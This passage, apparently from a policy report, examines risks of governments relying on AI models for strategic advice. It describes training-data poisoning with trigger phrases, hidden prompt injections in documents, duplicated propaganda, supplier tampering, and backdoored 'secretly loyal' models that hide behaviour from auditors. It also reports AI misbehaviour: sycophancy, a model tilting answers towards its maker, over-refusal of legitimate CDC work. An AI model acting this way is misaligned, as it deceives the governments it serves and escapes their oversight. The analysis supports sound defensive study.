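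The last source is the system prompt, the instructions that whoever deploys a model places before the user's question. Small changes to it can matter. In the nuclear benchmark, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points when added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. A supplier with its own interests could make such a change on purpose.

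### Stated objectives and sensitivity tables

A government can't fully solve this problem by telling the advisor its objectives, because people leave out a great deal that they take for granted. Touchent's prompt stated an objective, and most of the models pursued it by destroying a defenceless country, often when they were already winning.

Instructions also steer models imperfectly. Khan and colleagues told models to answer survey questions as people in 15 countries would. The gap between the models' answers and those people's answers was about six times the gap between countries. Using software to optimise the prompt reduced this to about twice the gap between countries.

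Mazeika and colleagues tried changing a model's values directly by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in new scenarios. A state could do the same with a real assembly, though the assembly would need to meet well before a crisis.

Keeping the largest value judgments out of the model is simpler. The advisor would estimate the probabilities and consequences, and the government's own staff would apply the weights where ministers can see them. A sensitivity table for the fishing dispute could show how the advice changes with the numbers.

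| Loss from a war | 3% risk of war | 5% risk of war | 8% risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 300 | refuse | concede | concede |
| 600 | concede | concede | concede |

A minister who puts the harm from a war at 600 should concede in every column, so she does not need to argue about the risk. If she puts it at 300, whether she should concede depends on whether the risk is 3% or 5%.

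Such tables quickly become too large. Five uncertain quantities with three values each give 243 combinations, and whoever chooses which of them to show makes a value judgment. Often one sentence would be more useful, such as "concede if you think a war would be more than 20 times as bad as losing the fishing rights".

A table also covers only the options somebody put in it. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of the nuclear prompts with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. Each time, they proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the list.

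### Advisors with known leanings

A government could also keep several advisors whose leanings it knows. In a 1985 paper on the value of biased information, the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational leader may do better with a biased advisor than with a neutral one. Advice is useful only if it could change the decision, and a recommendation that goes against the advisor's bias is especially strong evidence.

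Suppose again that refusing the rival's demand leads to war in 5% of cases. Two advisors interpret the same reports equally well, and the reports contain a strong warning, a weak warning or no warning.

| What the reports contain | Disputes where refusing leads to war | Disputes where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 20% | 2% |
| Weak warning | 40% | 38% |
| No warning | 40% | 60% |

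The hawk recommends conceding only after a strong warning, while the dove recommends it after any warning. The president hears only "concede" or "refuse" and updates the 5% based on that answer.

| Advisor | Risk of war after "concede" | Risk of war after "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 34% | 4.1% |
| Dove | 7.3% | 3.4% |

A president who puts the loss from war at 100 should concede only if the risk of war is above 10%, so she leans towards refusing. Only the hawk can change her mind, by recommending a concession. Her successor puts the loss at 250 and should concede if the risk is above 4%, so he leans towards conceding. Only the dove can change his mind, by recommending a refusal. Each leader therefore gets more from the advisor who shares their leaning.

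A like-minded advisor helps only if it sometimes disagrees, so Calvert's argument does not justify surrounding oneself with flatterers. A president who can consult both a dove and a hawk does better still. If the dove says "concede" and the hawk says "refuse", she knows that the warning was weak. An advisor that reported the strength of the warning would tell her the same thing, so Calvert's argument matters most when advisors give only a recommendation.

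The leanings also have to be stable, and the nuclear benchmark suggests that current models' leanings often are not. Suppose the hawk randomly says "concede" in 15% of the cases where it would normally say "refuse". The risk of war after its "concede" is then only 9%, which is too low to change the first president's mind. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would remove some of this noise.

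People may also fail to correct for a bias they know about. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports experiments in which partisan chatbots' bias could influence the decisions of people who discussed political topics with them. A label that says "hawk" may therefore not be enough. The president's staff could instead correct for the bias themselves and tell her that the risk of war is now 34% or 4.1%, without saying which course the hawk recommended.

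## Manipulation of the information an advisor receives

A rival that cannot reach the advisor itself can still influence what it reads. In the border example, the rival can plant something in every part of the information feed, and also in the text that the model learned from in training. (The supplier could also tamper with the model directly, which is a separate problem.)

| Where the rival acts | What it does | What makes this hard |
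|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes text and hopes developers collect it | It cannot know which pages the developers will keep |
| Search results | Publishes pages for the advisor to find | Better sources usually crowd them out |
| Documents | Hides instructions to the model in the text | The model that reads them may have few powers |
| Secret intelligence | Supplies forged papers and false agents | Genuine sources may contradict them |
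| Observed behaviour | Moves troops or stages talks for the watchers | It costs time, fuel and soldiers |

Public evidence is much better for the first three than for the last two, because anyone can test a chatbot on web pages, while intelligence services rarely publish how others fooled them.

### Text planted in training data

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, which anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish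 after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The experiments did not test whether 250 documents could change a model's opinions, although people often cite the result as evidence that they can. The models behaved normally until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not check whether this effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Staff would easily notice gibberish, but a government could still lose its advisor in the middle of a crisis.

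Later work comes closer to what a hostile state would want. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added public discussion favouring one of two entities to models' training text. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a 65-million-parameter model favoured that entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Training to follow instructions removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. Those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the shift, compared with about 40% in the smallest. Even the lowest poisoning rate in the study, 0.001%, is about six times the share that Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up of their largest models' training text.

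So far, planting a trigger looks easy and shifting an opinion looks harder. These results come from small models and may not hold for frontier ones, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning also depends on how far its training has progressed.

States publish material that ends up in training archives. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are still a tiny part of the archive, which adds around two billion pages a month.

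DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had absorbed by giving it the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. The web archive Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. It had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Text from a Chinese network did not get into the archive because the network's pages loaded it in a way the archive's software could not read.

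DFRLab concludes that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models. Its results don't justify that much confidence, because Llama's training data ended before most of those articles existed, and because a model can recite an article without treating its claims as true. Developers can also filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers left out the Pravda sites and other sites under EU sanctions.

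### The Pravda network and chatbots

Text can reach an advisor much faster through search, since a model can read a page minutes after someone publishes it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based Pravda network. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the stories as disinformation in another 48% of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

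A month later, an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The team, working from Manchester and Bern, asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

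Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for grouping claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown counts the flagged claims separately, which weakens the last criticism. The point about obscure questions is stronger, because in the academic study, too, nearly all the citations of Pravda came from questions about narrow details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation of the models does.

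These explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them. The disagreement is mostly about how often an ordinary user will encounter the problem, and on that the academic study is more convincing. But a government, unlike an ordinary user, asks questions such as whether a particular village fell this morning or which brigade has moved, and the rival may be the only one who has published anything about them.

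GDI, which tracks disinformation, tested these gaps in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, but often with a warning. Claude stated the claim as fact in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, one of Mistral's answers was a plain yes. Claude's answer attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that the only reports it had found were from Russian state media quoting that ministry.

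Whether a chatbot repeats false information can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* describes how France 24 tested Microsoft's Copilot on a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Governments that work in smaller languages therefore have more reason to worry, although any government with its own satellites and embassies can collect some of the missing information itself.

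### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose a rival state's foreign ministry publishes a policy paper containing a line, invisible to human readers, that instructs any AI system reading the paper to describe the rival's intentions as peaceful. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike a false claim, the hidden line is an attempt to direct the advisor in place of the person who assigned its task.

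David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to stop. Databases can keep commands strictly separate from data, and developers used that separation to defeat SQL injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing in the text to mark which is which. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, but David C thinks a complete fix may never exist, and that people should not use language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

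His preferred defence is to limit the damage by giving a model that reads an outsider's text no more power than the outsider has. Taken literally, this rules out a strategic advisor, which has to read what rivals write and then influence a president. A government could instead divide the work between two models. One would read the policy paper and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as dates, places and numbers of troops, and the other would see only the form. This would block hidden orders but not false numbers. The advisor would also miss the paper's tone, which is sometimes what a diplomat most wants to know.

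### Forged reports and staged behaviour

Human intelligence staffs have often fallen for deception. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais instead of in Normandy. They gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and had double agents confirm that it existed. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings.

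The plan worked partly because German commanders already thought Calais was the most likely place. Language models seem to have the same weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a false answer more often if they already found it plausible. A rival with some idea of what the advisor expects can save effort by forging evidence that supports those expectations.

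An AI advisor has some advantages over the German staff whom the Allies tried to deceive with dummy landing craft. It can compare every photograph with every intercepted call, so a deception has to stay consistent across more channels, and it does not tire after weeks of nightly exercises. But because it is software, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, whereas two analysts trained in the same office may still disagree. A rival with access to the same model can also test a deception on it until it works, while the Allies had to guess how German officers would interpret the dummy craft.

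### One source counted as five

Deceivers can also make one source look like many. Juan Pujol, a double agent who worked for Britain, sent Germany reports from 27 agents he had invented. The Pravda network does something similar on a larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, which further obscures the original source.

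To see how much this matters, suppose the government puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and then a report arrives that is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. (This ratio is the likelihood ratio.) The odds were 1 to 9, and the report multiplies them by 3, which makes the chance 25%. If the rival plants five copies of the report and the advisor treats them as independent, it multiplies by 3 five times:

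$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 3 = \frac{1}{3}\ \Rightarrow\ 25\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 3^5 = 27\ \Rightarrow\ 96\%$$

| Copies the advisor counts as independent | Estimated chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

Four of the five reports contain no new information, so the estimate should still be 25%. It should be lower if the government knows that the rival plants such reports. Suppose reports like these would appear in 60% of real build-ups to an attack and 20% of harmless ones, but the rival also plants one in half of the harmless cases that would otherwise have none. Reports then appear in 60% of both kinds of build-up, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%.

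Some language models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed models 80 false claims about invented people, in news reports with identical text from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three, and phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Both are small open-weight models, and a frontier model might do better, as Claude did when asked about Volnoye.

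An advisor may recognise that several reports share a source and still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models can do this with medical papers from the same clinical trial.

### A rival that can ask the same model

If a government's advisor runs on a model that anyone can use, a rival can practise by asking that model what it would recommend to the government, which it cannot do with a human staff. In the fishing dispute, the rival could describe its demand in a hundred ways, with milder and harsher threats, and look for the mildest threat at which the model usually advises giving in.

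The rival's copy would lack the secret reports and instructions that the government gives its own advisor. Models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, as the nuclear benchmark showed, so the rival learns how often the model gives each answer but cannot be sure which one the president will see. Knowing those frequencies would often be enough to choose a threat.

Predictable AI advice also changes how a government's own people behave. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an advisor who knows roughly what an AI will recommend but does not know whether the decision maker will ask it. The advisor's best response is to slant their own advice in the opposite direction from the AI's.

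An advisor who only wants the president to make the right decision may still misreport his view to offset an AI's advice. In an invented example, a general thinks the president should call up 40,000 reservists, which is also her own first guess, and he knows that the AI will say 60,000. If she always consults the AI and gives equal weight to her guess, his number and the AI's, he should tell her 20,000 so that the average is 40,000. If there is only an even chance that she will consult it, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula has him say about 33,800. She then calls up about 36,900 if she does not ask the AI and 44,600 if she does, so she misses 40,000 either way.

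The model assumes that the president takes each number at face value. If she corrected for the general's adjustment, the problem of cheap talk would return. She could prevent much of the adjustment by having him write down his number before anyone knows the AI's recommendation, and by keeping a record of how accurate his numbers turn out to be.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people, most of whom mixed their own first guess with the advice they saw to reach a final answer. When one AI's advice offset the other's error, the average final error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the result was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The advice was adjusted to help people, but a foreign envoy could use the same method to move a president towards a number that suits the envoy's own government.

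Predictability can help deter an invasion, because a rival that foresees a firm response has a reason not to attack. It is harmful when the two sides are trying to outguess each other. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes. If the advisor always chooses the northern pass, the attacker will always go south. Choosing by coin toss would stop half the attacks on average, but the government would have to justify to parliament leaving a province's defence to chance.

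### Defences and what they cost

The most basic defence is to record provenance, meaning where each report came from and who handled it. The government's own systems have to attach this record, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models change how much weight they give a report based on its claimed source, even when nothing proves the claim. Recording provenance also conflicts with the secrecy of intelligence services, which hide their agents' identities even from colleagues. Two agencies may be paying the same informant without knowing it, and the advisor can find out only if both reveal the informant's name to the system, which would make the system a valuable target for foreign spies.

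Once the advisor knows which reports share a source, it can count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) mentions systems that keep one report from each related group. But grouping too broadly discards independent evidence. If the five reports in the example had come from five independent witnesses, a system that kept only one would leave the government's estimate at 25% when it should be 96%.

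Blocking known propaganda sites is easy but may do little to keep their claims out of an advisor's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), though so small a test could easily miss a real effect. The same claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list. A government also needs to know what its rival is claiming in its propaganda, since a sudden change can be a warning.

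Staff can also check for manipulation by running an isolated copy of the advisor. This copy could work offline, using only secret reports, while another reads only public sources. If the public copy puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the isolated one at 15%, the staff should find out which public reports account for the gap. The isolated copy's knowledge goes out of date, though, and isolation does not help against poisoned training data, because every copy was trained on it.

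Finally, a government can employ a red team to attack the system as an enemy would. It could give the team a copy of the advisor and a month to try to make it recommend mobilising against a harmless exercise. Good teams are expensive, and rivals would want to steal the list of tricks that worked. A low success rate can also be misleading. If 2% of the team's forgeries fool the advisor, a rival that can test 100 different ones on its own copy has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. David C recommends logging a system's activity, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts and the failures leave traces, but a rival that rehearses on its own copy leaves none in the government's logs.

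Too much suspicion also does harm. When the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected to the United States in 1964, CIA officers suspected that Moscow had sent him, and the agency locked him up for about three years before accepting that he was genuine. An advisor that ignored everything a rival might have planted would ignore most of what the rival's soldiers, ministers and newspapers do in public, so its estimate of the chance of an attack would stay close to 10% even when the attack was real.

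## Dependence on foreign and commercial suppliers

The supplier of an AI advisor, meaning the company or foreign state that builds, hosts or updates the model, can influence its advice more directly than a rival that has to slip material into what the advisor reads. Very few states can train a frontier model, so most governments would have to buy strategic advice from a company, usually an American or Chinese one, that has to obey its own government.

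### What a supplier can do

Suppose the government in the fishing dispute consults a commercial chatbot that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can cut off access, keep the best version for favoured customers, or change the model without notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered its users, and withdrew the update within days. A minister who showed the chatbot her plan that weekend would have got more praise than a week earlier, without knowing that the model had changed.

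The supplier can usually also see the questions a government asks, which can reveal more than the answers. A cabinet that repeatedly asks what would happen if it gave up its fishing rights is clearly considering doing so. Keeping the servers in the country solves only part of this problem, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad.

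The supplier's training and filters determine what the model refuses to answer. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The supplier also writes the rules of use, which can forbid tasks the model would perform. It can raise the price once a ministry has built its work around the model. If moving to another model would cost the ministry $50 million, the supplier can charge nearly that much extra before the ministry has a reason to leave.

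Finally, the supplier can bias the advice on matters that affect its own interests. The number of these powers a supplier has depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Supplier's power | Chatbot on the supplier's computers | Fixed copy on the government's own network | Open-weight model run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | at any moment | only to later versions | none after the download |
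| Change the model | at any moment | only by supplying a new version | none |
| See the questions | yes, though a contract may forbid it | no | no |
| Set refusals | yes | yes, in training | yes, but the government can retrain the model |
| Set rules of use | yes | yes, by contract | by licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Raise prices | yes | when the contract ends | no |
| Tilt the advice | yes | yes | yes |

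The last row is the same in every column because the supplier introduces the bias when it trains the model. When Shulman's official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a proposal that suits the company, the official cannot tell from the answer whether OpenAI planned this, the model was trained on many of OpenAI's own policy papers, or the proposal is simply a good one.

A tilt can also arise without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some controversial questions. Its developer said the model had identified itself as the company's product and searched for the company's and Musk's views in order to match them.

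Asking a second company's model would help the official detect a tilt towards OpenAI. It would help much less with whether to regulate AI at all or whether ministries should buy more of it, since every AI company has a stake in those answers. An answer against the maker's interest is stronger evidence, for the reason Calvert gave about biased advisors. If ChatGPT recommends strict rules for OpenAI, the official can be fairly confident that OpenAI's interests did not produce the recommendation.

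### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented dispute between a state and its AI supplier began over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably.

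On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

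Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the statute before her covers sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other statute, which covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. On the court's reading, ordinary training and safety restrictions can count as manipulation.

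A federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In the majority's view, the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

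The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

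The Pentagon's memo justifying the label had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. But according to the court record, once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any change requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its rules of use. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

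The appeals court's point about training matters for a strategic advisor because the refusals and the implied weight on foreign lives are already in the model when it arrives, and isolating the model does not remove them. But the same is true of models from any company that replaces Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The case shows that a supplier may refuse its government's terms on principle. It is not evidence that a supplier would withhold advice on a war, because the disputed terms had nothing to do with advising leaders and the Pentagon's contract explicitly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* objects that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A Pentagon official testified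 that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for them. If so, having to make that call would be a serious flaw in an arrangement for crises.

In this case the US government ended the supply, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Some agencies blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. A ministry can thus lose its advisor because of a dispute it has no part in. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude more heavily, set a deadline of 180 days. By April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

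### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time,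 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the cause as a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's own assessment, and the Commerce Department's reasoning is not public.

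The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, and Fable notifies the user when this happens. A ministry would need to know which of its questions a weaker model had answered.

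No contract with Anthropic could have protected a foreign government from this order, because Anthropic did not make the decision. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American companies' main products can disappear at short notice.

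The case is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off an ally to win a dispute. Washington's stated concern was security, the order applied to all foreigners, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The order also affected a service that Anthropic itself ran. If a supplier had been allowed to install a fixed copy inside a foreign ministry, that copy would probably have kept running, because the supplier could not have switched it off.

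### Restricted releases

Governments and companies can also limit a model before its release. According to Ya Libnan, concerns within the US government forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would reserve Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers because it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk.

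Two governments that both use Astra can therefore have advisors with different abilities. The difference might matter a great deal to a minister who asks whether a rival could disable her country's power grid, since her version may refuse to work out how it could be done. But the restriction concerned hacking, and nothing suggests that OpenAI held back Astra's skill at diplomacy or forecasting.

### Secret loyalties

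A supplier could also build a model that appears to serve the government but serves someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a model to a human spy. The paper is mainly about the risk that a small group uses advanced AI to seize a state. A government official or a foreign power could plant the loyalty, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the greatest danger, especially once they have replaced their employees with AI systems that obey them.

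The loyalty could then pass from one generation of models to the next. A chief executive could tell the AIs that do the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. If those researchers were human, at least one of them might tell a journalist. The new model would help design its successor and give it the same loyalty. After a few generations, models with this loyalty might be advising ministries and running weapons, and no human except the chief executive would know.

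All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges, but the basic method already works on a small scale. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

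A disloyal advisor would be harder to catch than a disloyal programmer, because a bad program contains a flaw that somebody can find. Suppose 1 in 200 of the questions an advisor gets are about its maker's home country, and on those it recommends a slightly lower tariff than it should, but it is otherwise honest. Auditors who read 200 random answers have a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of seeing none of the biased ones. Any they do see will look like ordinary judgments about tariffs.

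Swapping the countries' names could expose a consistent bias if auditors already suspect a particular country, but not a loyalty that appears only with a trigger they have not guessed. Forethought wants auditors to inspect the training data, the training code and the model itself, but expects detection to be very difficult if the company's technology is far ahead of the auditors'.

Forethought therefore wants companies to limit who can plant a loyalty in a model. Security rules would bind even senior executives, and AI systems that do research would refuse to help. It also wants governments to buy AI for military systems from several independent suppliers. If they did the same for strategic advice, a single disloyal model's advice would compete with advice from honest ones.

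### What states can do about it

Fable's suspension set off a debate among researchers over whether Europe should build its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable and should instead secure access to them through contracts tied to data centres, backed by credible threats in trade policy.

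A national model protects a state against foreign orders and lets it choose what the model refuses and which values it follows. South Korea's government selected five teams in August 2025 to build national models. In January 2026 it dropped the cloud business of the search company Naver from the contest because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in September 2025 and documented its training data, so anyone can inspect what it learned from. This helps against hidden loyalties, but Apertus is far less capable than the frontier models.

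Catching up would be enormously expensive. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* puts Europe's share of the world's computing power for AI at 5%, against more than 75% for the United States. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, had "fallen far behind". A state that buys from a domestic company also still depends on a supplier. The Pentagon's dispute was with an American company, and a domestic chief executive has more to gain than a foreign one from swaying the country's politics.

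Running a foreign open-weight model domestically costs much less than developing one, and its maker cannot switch it off or read the questions. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, that it had built on Qwen. But a downloaded model keeps the biases its maker trained into it. A US government evaluation found in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, though the evaluators had a stake in the comparison. Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones, and their makers may stop publishing them. For that reason, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants Europe to have several suppliers of its own.

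Using several suppliers protects a government only if one event cannot stop them all. Suppose a company's own troubles take its model away 3% of the time, an order from its government takes away all of that country's models 2% of the time, and the two are unrelated. (These numbers are invented.)

| Suppliers | Share of the time with no advisor | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 18 |
| Two from the same country | 2.1% | 8 |
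| Two from different countries | 0.2% | 1 |

Adding a second American supplier cuts outages by more than half, but American government orders cause most of the remaining ones. A Chinese supplier would keep the service running during those, but a NATO member would hesitate to share war plans with it. Each supplier that hosts its own model is also another company that can read the state's questions.

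Contracts can settle the price, how much notice the supplier must give before changing the model, and who may see the questions. A government can also ask for escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the model and hands it over if the supplier stops serving the customer. Businesses often do this with ordinary software, but a copy of a frontier model would go out of date within months, and the government would need its own data centre to run it. The supplier's government could also forbid the handover, since the Fable order covered foreign access of every kind, so escrow protects better against a supplier's bankruptcy than against a hostile state.

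A state can make such an order less attractive by hosting infrastructure the supplier needs. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and a group of companies including OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. The site gives the UAE some bargaining power, but it needs American chips, and the Commerce Department, which sent the Fable letter, decides whether to license their export. The UAE also develops open-weight models, such as Falcon. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in decisions about access rather than have controls imposed on them.

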